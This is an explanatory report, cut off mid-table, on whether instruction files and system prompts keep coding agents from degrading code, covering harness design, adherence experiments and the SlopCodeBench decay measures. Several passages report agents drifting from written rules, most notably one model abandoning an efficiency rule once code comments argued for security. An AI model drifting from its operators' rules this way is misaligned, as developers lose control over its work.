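# Whether written rules and system prompts keep coding agents from degrading a codebase

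## Instruction files, system prompts and how code quality is measured

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands, over many steps, to complete a task. Widely used coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers give these agents standing written instructions, such as how to run the tests, which libraries to use and where new code belongs. Some of those instructions are meant to keep the code easy to change. An agent can finish a task correctly and still leave the project harder to change, because it copied logic that already existed, invented an awkward abstraction or added another special case to a function that was already too long. This damage adds up over many tasks, and programmers call the result degradation or decay.

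Experiments can test whether written rules keep coding agents from degrading a codebase. To understand those experiments, readers need some idea of how a rule reaches the model and how researchers measure whether code has become harder to change.

### How an instruction file reaches the model

A language model takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, does this for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until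 the model replies without requesting a tool.

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) uses "context" to mean the complete input to a single model call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a rule can affect the two-hundredth step only if its text, or a summary of it, is still in the context at that step. Because a new session starts with an empty context, developers write the project's rules in an instruction file, which is a text file in the repository (the version-controlled folder that holds the project). The harness loads this file at the start of every session.

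The two main instruction files are CLAUDE.md, which belongs to Claude Code, and AGENTS.md, an open format. AGENTS.md grew out of work by several makers of coding agents, including OpenAI and Cursor, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now maintains it. Both files are plain Markdown, which is ordinary text with headings and bullet points, and AGENTS.md has no required fields. As of February 2026, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md, according to Galster and colleagues. By October it did so in any repository without a CLAUDE.md, according to van der Lee (2026) in *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow*. It can also read both files together, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

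A project can hold many such files. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads the developer's personal file first, then goes folder by folder from the top of the repository down to the folder where the developer launched it. It takes at most one file per folder and joins the texts in that order. It stops adding files when they total 32 KiB, unless the developer raises the limit, so the model never sees a rule beyond that point. Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in and above the working folder in full, whatever their length, but loads a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. Anthropic still advises developers to keep files under 200 lines, because it says longer files reduce adherence, the share of cases in which the agent follows a rule.

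The place where the text lands affects its authority. In Codex, on Bolin's account, the model receives the following at the start of a session, from top to bottom:

1. a system message that OpenAI's server supplies
2. descriptions of the available tools
3. instructions for the particular model, which ship with Codex
4. a message about file and network permissions, plus any extra "developer" instructions from the configuration
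5. the text of the instruction files
6. the current folder and shell
7. the user's request

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an agent's maker places before anything the user writes. In Codex, it consists of the system message and the instructions that ship with the agent. Each message has a role, and the roles, in descending order of weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. The instruction file has the user role, the same as the request that follows it. Claude Code similarly delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt, and a developer who wants a rule inside the system prompt has to pass it with a command-line option at every launch. If the file conflicts with a request in the chat, the request takes precedence under the convention set by the maintainers of AGENTS.md.

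That ranking describes how the model should weigh the texts it receives, but no code enforces it. OpenAI tells developers that a file closer to the working folder overrides earlier guidance because it appears later in the combined prompt. The earlier rule stays in the prompt, so the model receives both. Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

If a developer forbids a command in Claude Code's settings, the harness blocks it no matter what the model produces. The harness also runs hooks, which are scripts triggered at fixed moments such as after every file edit, regardless of what the model chooses. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md, by contrast, as "context, not enforced configuration". Sharma (2026) likewise writes in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* that nothing in the agent checks whether it followed the rules in an instruction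 file. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns of an "illusion of control" among developers who write that a file will "ensure" some behaviour, when it can only make that behaviour more likely.

Rules about code quality are mostly written as instructions, which the harness doesn't enforce. Anthropic recommends settings for blocking tools, commands and file paths, and CLAUDE.md for "code style and quality guidelines". Duke University's guide to Codex, *Introduction and Control Model*, likewise assigns hard boundaries to configuration, and behaviour and style to AGENTS.md. This is probably because a harness can detect a forbidden command by its name but has no comparable way to detect a bad abstraction.

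### How common the files are and what developers put in them

On 27 November 2026, Sharma found 1.4 million AGENTS.md files and 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files in public GitHub repositories. In August 2025 there were roughly 20,000 AGENTS.md files. A large repository may keep one in each subfolder, so the number of projects is smaller than these totals. About 719,000 of the AGENTS.md files were at the top level of a repository. The totals also include a great many small personal projects. Among the 100 repositories with the most stars, 52 had some kind of instruction file, including the Linux kernel.

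Galster and colleagues used a more selective sample. They took 32,564 active open-source repositories that a language model had classed as properly engineered projects based on their README files, and searched them for the configuration files of five coding agents. They found such files in 2,853 repositories, about one in eleven. Of these, 90.6% had an instruction file. CLAUDE.md was the most common, appearing in 45.9% of the repositories with an instruction file, followed by AGENTS.md at 39.5% and Copilot's own format at 36.0%. Hooks and other executable mechanisms were rare. The count leaves out ordinary lint rules and tests, which apply to human and machine contributors alike, so a project where the survey found only a CLAUDE.md may still have had automatic checks. The snapshot dates from February 2026 and has aged. A follow-up published in May, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*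 (2026), reports agent configuration in 4,738 repositories, from an only slightly larger starting sample.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories for *Agent READMEs*, the fullest source on what these files contain. They describe the files as generally long and difficult to read, with a median length of 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex. Two people independently sorted a random sample of 332 files by topic, agreeing on about 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

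| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| Maintenance, including readability | 44.6% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Developers evidently use the files to describe structure and style as well as to list commands. However, the categories are too broad to show how many files contain a rule against duplication. "Architecture" includes both plain descriptions of a system's main components and rules about which components may depend on which, and "maintenance" includes advice on finding bugs.

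The files also grow. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the agent, changed in more than one commit (a recorded change to the repository). The median commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every agent. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 of the later commits by hand and labelled 66 as adding instructions and at most 19 as removing any, so old rules have plenty of time to go out of date.

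A short invented file shows the kinds of rule that matter for degradation:

```
Rules for the invoicing service

- Before writing a new helper function, search src/shared/ and reuse one that fits.
- Do not copy code from one module into another.
- Only files in src/storage/ may import the database driver.
```

The line about helper functions is a positive instruction because it names something the agent should do. The line about copying is a prohibition, which some papers call a negative constraint. The line about the database driver is an architecture rule because it fixes which part of the program may depend on which. The architecture rule is by far the easiest to check, since a short script can read every import statement and list the violations. A program can also find copied code if the copies still resemble each other. No simple program can decide whether an existing helper "fits",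 so the developer depends on the model for that judgement.

### What degradation looks like

Duplication is the most familiar form of degradation. If the same tax calculation appears in four places and a developer corrects only three, the fourth still has the bug. Coding agents are particularly prone to duplicating code because an agent may rewrite a function that already exists in a file it hasn't read.

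A poor abstraction harms a codebase more slowly. An abstraction is a function, class or interface that hides some detail behind a name, so the rest of the program doesn't have to deal with it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files. Later requirements add JavaScript and C++, then matching by grammatical structure, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent can write Python-specific logic throughout the first version, or it can start by building a common interface for parsers, the components that read each language. Both versions pass the same tests at first, but the Python-specific one has to be reworked every time a language is added, while the other only needs another parser.

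Complexity can also build up in a few functions. When given a new requirement, agents tend to add another branch to a function that already does roughly the right job, without changing how the work is divided among functions. In one solution to the code-search task, a single function reached 117 lines, with branches for every kind of rule and every kind of match inside one loop. Researchers measure structure separately because the pass rate, the share of tests or tasks that the code passes, can stay the same while this happens.

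### The measures

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. In practice, it is 1 plus the number of points where the code can branch, such as an "if" or a loop. A function with three "if" statements therefore has a cyclomatic complexity of 4, whether they follow one another or sit inside each other. Most programmers find the nested version much harder to read. Cognitive complexity, an alternative measure, reflects this by adding more for nested branches, so three "if" statements in a row score 3, while three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

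Static analysis examines code without running it. A static-analysis tool checks code against a catalogue of suspicious patterns, such as a variable that nothing uses or an error handler that discards the error, and issues a warning for each match. The number of warnings depends on the catalogue and rises with the amount of code, so comparisons between projects have to account for size. Duplicated-line density is the share of lines that belong to a block appearing more than once.

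Orlanski and colleagues built two measures of their own for code that an agent extends again and again (both rose in about three quarters of their runs). The first, structural erosion, captures complexity that gathers in a few functions. Each function *f* gets a mass, its cyclomatic complexity (CC) times the square root of its number of source lines (SLOC):

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

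The square root keeps sheer length from swamping the complexity. Erosion is then the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10, a cutoff borrowed from the code-analysis tool Radon:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with } CC > 10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|
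| 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The total mass is 152. Only the largest function exceeds the cutoff, so erosion is 120/152, or 0.79.

In this example, erosion would drop to zero if the large function had a complexity of 10 instead of 12, although the program would hardly have changed. Erosion is also a share, so it falls when the rest of the program grows. Adding ten more functions, each with complexity 3 and 16 lines, would lower it to 120/272, or 0.44, even though the large function stayed the same. The jumps at the cutoff should partly even out across many programs, but the effect of added code may not, which is a good reason to measure the amount of superfluous code as well.

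The other measure, verbosity, does that:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are flagged or cloned}}{\text{all lines}}$$

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are flagged, cloned or both. A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a loop that rebuilds a list where a built-in filter would do, or a variable used only once. It is cloned if it belongs to a structural duplicate of other code. In a program of 1,000 lines with 200 flagged lines, 150 cloned lines and 50 that are both, verbosity is 300/1,000, or 0.30, because lines that are both count once. The patterns come from cases the researchers had observed, accepted good practice and complaints on social media, so the score depends on their judgement of what counts as waste.

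Older indices combine several properties into one maintainability score. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to combine wordiness and concentrated complexity because either can increase without the other. For example, complexity can build up in one function while the program barely grows.

All of these measures assess the form of the code, so they can miss some of the worst damage. A clone detector finds passages that look alike. If an agent overlooks an existing date parser and writes a second one in a different style, the project has two functions for one job, but the duplication score may not change. Good code can also get a worse score. If two countries' tax rules happen to need identical code this year, a developer who expects the laws to diverge is right to keep the two copies separate, even though merging them would improve the score.

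An abstraction that fits its subject badly is the hardest flaw to measure. For example, an agent might store refunds as invoices with a negative amount. The functions are short, no code is repeated and the tests pass, so every measure above looks good. Then the accounts department asks for refunds that cover several invoices at once, and developers have to redo the whole design.

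## Whether agents follow instruction files and finish more tasks with them

In experiments and surveys from 2026, coding agents followed most of the rules in their instruction files most of the time, but how often they did so varied widely between rules and between tasks. The files barely changed how many tasks the agents finished.

### How often agents follow the rules

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested an unambiguous rule. A line in CLAUDE.md told Claude Code to start the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A script compared the repository before and after each session to find new and changed functions, then checked whether each began with exactly that comment. In sessions without the file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so every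 comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the file, where the rule appeared in it, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. The contradiction was an instruction in AGENTS.md to write clean function bodies with no comments inside them. The main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, working on five tasks in a small web-application template.

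| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction, where a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by roughly ten to one and nineteen to one, respectively. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about six percentage points.

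It isn't clear why structure mattered so little. Earlier research found that language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input, but mostly in tests where the model had to find one fact to answer a question. McMillan suggests, tentatively, that a standing rule may work differently because no question refers to it. Even 500 lines is short compared with the inputs on which researchers have seen models lose track of information. The contradiction was worded in general terms, and one that repeated the rule's wording might have reduced adherence more. The result gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, but doesn't refute it. McMillan scored only one rule, so a longer file may still have reduced adherence to the others.

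The task made a much bigger difference. Adherence was 84.4% when the agent built a single button component and 45.1% when it refactored a sidebar. It was 71.3% when the agent built an analytics dashboard, which involved about as many functions as the sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code. Agents may generally follow rules less well when they change existing code, which would be a problem for maintenance, but one task isn't enough to show this. Adherence also depended on the model and the project. With the same files, it was 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Sonnet's adherence dropped to 56.7% on a larger codebase.

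Adherence also fell as a session went on. Each further function that the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. The odds are the probability *p* that the agent adds the comment divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{odds after } n \text{ more functions} = \text{odds} \times 0.944^{\,n}$$

An agent that starts at 70% has odds of 2.33. After ten more functions, the odds fall to 2.33 × 0.56 = 1.31, or 57%.

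That figure averages quite different patterns. In the dashboard task the odds fell by 17% per function, while in a task that added a login system there was no steady decline. The steepest drop was in the dashboard's component files, where 98% of the first three functions carried the comment but only 14% of the sixteenth to twenty-third did. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but the agents still complied in 55% of the functions after it, so they had not simply stopped following the rule. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so the finding needs replication. Every session also consisted of a single request, so the study doesn't show what happens in long conversations, where the harness may shorten or summarise earlier text. McMillan advises repeating the rule during the session with hooks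 and checking the result with linters.

Unlike following most rules about code quality, adding a fixed comment takes no judgement. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of rules. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several rounds of requests and 25 to 35 rules, and scored each rule the agent had a chance to follow or break. The rules fell into six families: code style, workflow, tool use, numerical limits, conditional rules and control of the agent's output. A seventh family, professional writing, appeared only in tasks without code. None of the families is devoted to duplication or architecture.

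An agent may comply with a rule because it would have done the same thing anyway, a problem that most tests of adherence ignore. Huang and colleagues therefore also scored separately the rules that go against a model's habits. To identify them, they ran tasks without the rule and recorded what models did by default for many of the rules, and relied on existing labels for the others. Overall adherence ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model did worse on the rules that went against habit, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, and adherence to those rules ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. This lower range is probably the better guide for code quality, since a rule against copying code only makes a difference when the agent would otherwise have copied it.

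Adherence also varied with the place where the rule stood:

| Where the rule stood | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Description of a tool | 83.1% |
| Project file, such as CLAUDE.md | 79.1% |
| Description of a skill (reusable instructions for one kind of job) | 78.6% |
| System prompt | 73.6% |
| User's request | 54.5% |

Huang and colleagues put each rule where a developer might plausibly write it, so different places held different kinds of rules. The figure for the user's request is lower partly because every rule placed there went against the models' habits. These figures therefore don't show that a developer should move rules out of the system prompt.

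In a smaller pilot, Huang and colleagues directly compared the places where a rule can be put. They put contradictory rules in two places at a time and swapped them between runs, for 916 runs on nine older models. The models followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's request about equally often. They usually followed any of these over tool descriptions, and they followed skill descriptions least. The tie is surprising because the official ranking of roles puts the system prompt above the user's request, while a model that favoured the latest text would put the request first. However, the pilot used only four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models showed this order individually.

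The exact percentages in *Harness-IF* deserve some caution because another language model, GPT-5.2, helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. The drop on rules that go against habit is more trustworthy because it also appeared, at about 13 points, among the rules that scripts alone could check. Huang and colleagues found that agents failed rules that required an action or set a minimum about as often (23.8%) as rules that forbade something or set a maximum (20.8%). These were different rules, though, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer rewords a prohibition as a positive instruction.

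Agents can also break a rule in the system prompt when comments in the code argue for a competing value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a rule that favoured efficiency and had code comments argue for security. By the ninth of twelve requests, the model was breaking the rule in every run. They did not test values such as readability.

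Laboratory tasks may not resemble the rules and code of real projects, so *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in public repositories. A language model extracted the instructions from each project's instruction file and wrote a small script to check each one. The scripts ran only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, which left 2,053 of the 6,552 instructions that had first seemed checkable. The instruction files came from a collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues published in 2025, so models that are now more than a year old probably made most of these commits.

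On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Small numbers exaggerate this split, because half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and an instruction with one commit can only score 0% or 100%. Still, among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86% either always or never. This may be because many rules describe what the surrounding code already does, which an agent would imitate with or without the file. Voria and colleagues had no commits made without the file for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether agents were following the instructions or imitating the code.

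Architecture rules scored 38.2%, compared with 63.6% for rules about implementation details. Only 40 architecture rules reached this stage, and the gap was not statistically significant after correction. The 38.2% is still discouraging for anyone who relies on such rules to preserve a project's structure.

The scripts were a considerable source of error. When one of the researchers checked 94 by hand, 27 did not test the rule properly. Often the script was too strict because it treated an example from the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. Others were too lenient and passed any commit in which they found nothing to check. The scripts also checked whole files rather than just the changed lines, so an agent could get credit or blame for code that was already there. Some of the rules that agents "never" followed probably had faulty scripts. The differences between agents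 (66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex) are also hard to interpret, since each agent worked in different projects under different rules.

### Whether agents finish more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of whether instruction files help agents solve programming problems. The test used two sets of Python tasks. The existing SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems from 11 popular repositories, none of which had an instruction file written by its developers. CTXBENCH, built for the study, has 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such files.

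Each agent attempted each task without an instruction file and again with one it had generated using its maker's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, it also attempted each task with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and by 2% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Even for the developers' files, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the files had no effect. Developers' files did do better than generated ones when the two were compared directly (p = 0.038). McMillan and others have cited the paper, which first appeared in February 2026,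 for the claim that instruction files tend to reduce success, but the latest version doesn't support that claim.

Generated instruction files increased the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. The developers' files raised the cost of a CTXBENCH task from $1.15 to $1.30 for Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2.

Agents tended to follow the instruction files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of improvement. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. For tools specific to one repository, the averages were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Agents with an instruction file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 produced about a fifth more reasoning text with the developers' files. The extra work costs money, and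 apparently little of it was what the agents needed to solve their tasks.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before first opening a file that the human solution had changed, even though many instruction files contain an overview of the repository. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer with them, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that an agent couldn't get from the repository itself, such as unusual conventions.

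The design of CTXBENCH may have left less for an instruction file to contribute. Many of the original issue descriptions were vague, so a language model rewrote them into detailed tasks with a section for specifications. An agent with a precise specification needs less background knowledge. Python may also be an easy case, because training data contains so much of it that models can use its usual tools without instructions.

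Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result in July with newer models: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The tasks came from three Python repositories, and each agent attempted each task three times under three conditions. In one, it had no instruction file. In another, it received the whole of AGENTS.md with the prompt. In the last, it got a hint to look things up in a folder of wiki pages. These are the pass rates over 288 runs:

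| Condition | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences amount to a few runs. On its own, this experiment is weak evidence that instruction files have no effect, because most tasks were so easy or so hard for a given agent that it always passed or always failed. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

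Khatri also examined failures in which the agent came close. One task in Google's firebase-admin-python library required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after the login had failed. In a task for the opshin compiler, the agent knew which kind of input to reject but connected the check wrongly. Khatri attributes these failures to a lack of skill that no fact in an instruction file would have supplied. To test this, Khatri repeated two of the near misses under all three conditions, for a total of 36 more runs. The file never turned a consistent failure into a pass. Claude Code solved the token task in two of three attempts without a file, one of three with AGENTS.md and none of three with the wiki, but three attempts per condition are too few to show that the extra text did harm.

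### Why files raise costs in one experiment and save time in another

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to contradict the finding that instruction files make agents more expensive. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, redo 124 small pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens, the units of text the model writes, fell 16.6%. They did not test whether the code was correct. They read 50 of the results and confirmed only that these were serious attempts at the task.

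Khatri proposed that such differences arise because putting a file into the prompt adds tokens. That could explain higher costs but hardly shorter running times. The choice of agent is also an unlikely explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues saw costs rise when they ran Codex with GPT-5.2, which is closely related to the model that Lulla and colleagues used.

The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Cost depends on the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent reads far more than it writes because the harness resends the growing prompt at every step. In Lulla and colleagues' runs, the median input was about 117,000 tokens without the file and 121,000 with it, while the median output was under 3,000 either way. So the typical run got faster and shorter, but not clearly cheaper. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because mean input fell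 by almost 10%, mainly through savings in a few very long runs.

The tasks also differed in size. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, whereas the human solutions in CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines and went up to 1,973. Lulla and colleagues also kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions. Finding the right place to edit is a large part of a small task, and they suspect that a project description saves some of that exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues, however, found no such saving from project overviews.

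The content of the instructions may matter most. The AGENTS.md file for opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This was an exploratory finding from five tasks and was not statistically significant. But a warning about slow tests would plausibly save time, and an instruction to test more would plausibly add time, even if agents follow both equally well. In the projects that Gloaguen and colleagues studied, agents did run more tests when they had a file.

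### Pass rates and code quality

An instruction file can thus change an agent's behaviour without changing the pass rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives three possible reasons for such a result: the average effect may be small, gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others, or the experiment may be too small to detect the effect. Khatri's sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues used many more tasks, so their results make a large general benefit unlikely, at least for well-specified problems in Python.

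These experiments do not measure whether instruction files prevent duplication and decay. The agent starts from a repository as its developers left it, makes one change and stops. The researchers run the tests and discard the code. Working code passes even if it duplicates a function or breaks an architecture rule. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri scored the structure of the code, and Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture whether a change is maintainable.

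Such a design can even count the added cost of a useful rule and miss its benefit. Suppose a file tells the agent to search the shared folder before it writes a new helper function. An agent that follows the rule spends several extra steps, finds an existing tax calculation and uses it. An agent without the rule writes its own calculation straight away. Both pass, but the agent that followed the rule costs more to run. The benefit comes when the tax rate changes and a developer has to correct one calculation instead of two, but the experiment ends before that happens.

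## Whether quality instructions slow decay when an agent keeps extending its own code

Researchers can observe decay only if they keep the agent's code and ask for another change. SlopCodeBench, the benchmark for which Orlanski and colleagues devised the erosion and verbosity scores, does this. It also includes the most direct test so far of written quality instructions. Three models attempted all of its problems with a bare prompt and again with two prompts that asked for clean code. The instructions made the code much simpler from the start, but it then mostly decayed about as fast as code written with the bare prompt.

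### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and has to extend its program to meet it. A problem has between three and eight checkpoints, and a run goes like this:

1. The agent starts without any code and receives the first specification. The text covers only what a user of the program can observe, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, with a few examples. It prescribes no functions, classes or files, so the agent chooses the internal structure.
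2. When the agent has finished, hidden tests run the program and compare its output with the correct output.
3. The researchers measure the erosion and verbosity of the code.
4. The session ends. The conversation, the shell history and any installed packages disappear, but the code stays.
5. A new session begins with the next specification, and the agent extends the code it finds.

Each session starts without the context of previous ones, so the agent has to work out its earlier design from the code. Much the same happens when developers open a new session for each task.

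The code-search tool has five checkpoints. At the first, the program searches Python files for matches to a list of rules, each either a fixed piece of text or a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of texts). The second adds two languages and lets a rule apply to only some languages. The third adds patterns that follow the grammar of the code. In these patterns, a placeholder like `$X` stands for any single code element, and if `$X` occurs twice, both places must contain the same text. The fourth adds automatic rewriting of matches, including a policy for rewrites that overlap, and the fifth adds three more languages.

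Orlanski and colleagues report several pass rates. The strict rate is the share of checkpoints at which the code passes all the tests for the current and earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate counts only the tests for the current checkpoint, and the core rate counts only the tests of its main functions. The strict rate is harsh because if the agent misses one edge case at the start and never fixes it, every later checkpoint fails too. The best of the 15 models, GPT 5.5, had a strict rate of 14.8%, and no model solved any problem from start to finish.

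### How quickly the code got worse

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The average complexity of a program's most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced a typical case in a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, its main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a handwritten loop. In that loop, each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, because the agent never wrote a helper function to handle both forms.

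This kind of copying accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns, such as variables used only once, grew by 0.3%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 maintained Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
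| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The levels are easier to compare than the growth rates, because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small, young program, while a commit may change only a few lines of a large one. Such a commit hardly affects a score measured as a share of the whole program. A high score also doesn't always mean decay. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. Still, only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

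### What the quality prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues put each prompt into the agent's system prompt and repeated it at every checkpoint, so the agent had the instructions in context whenever it started work. In the bare prompt, "just-solve", they told the agent to implement a program that fully meets the specification and said it did not need to do anything else.

The "anti-slop" prompt consisted mostly of prohibitions. Its three positive instructions about quality were to group related functions into files, keep the code clean and document it. It banned "god" functions and classes, meaning ones that do far too much, and listed eight more things to minimise:

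- unusual defensive checks and error handlers
- type conversions that only get around the type checker
- variables used only once
- comments that a human wouldn't add
- trivial wrappers
- heavy nesting
- if/else ladders
- large numbers of helper methods

The "plan-first" prompt contained the same eight items and three positive instructions, but no ban on god functions. It also told the agent to plan the work, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct in all edge cases, and then refactor. Since both prompts mix positive instructions with prohibitions, the experiment can't show which wording works better.

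| Model | Prompt | Strict rate | Isolated rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | just-solve | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 23.5% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 21.4% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | just-solve | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
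| | plan-first | 9.7% | 25.0% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | just-solve | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 24.0% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

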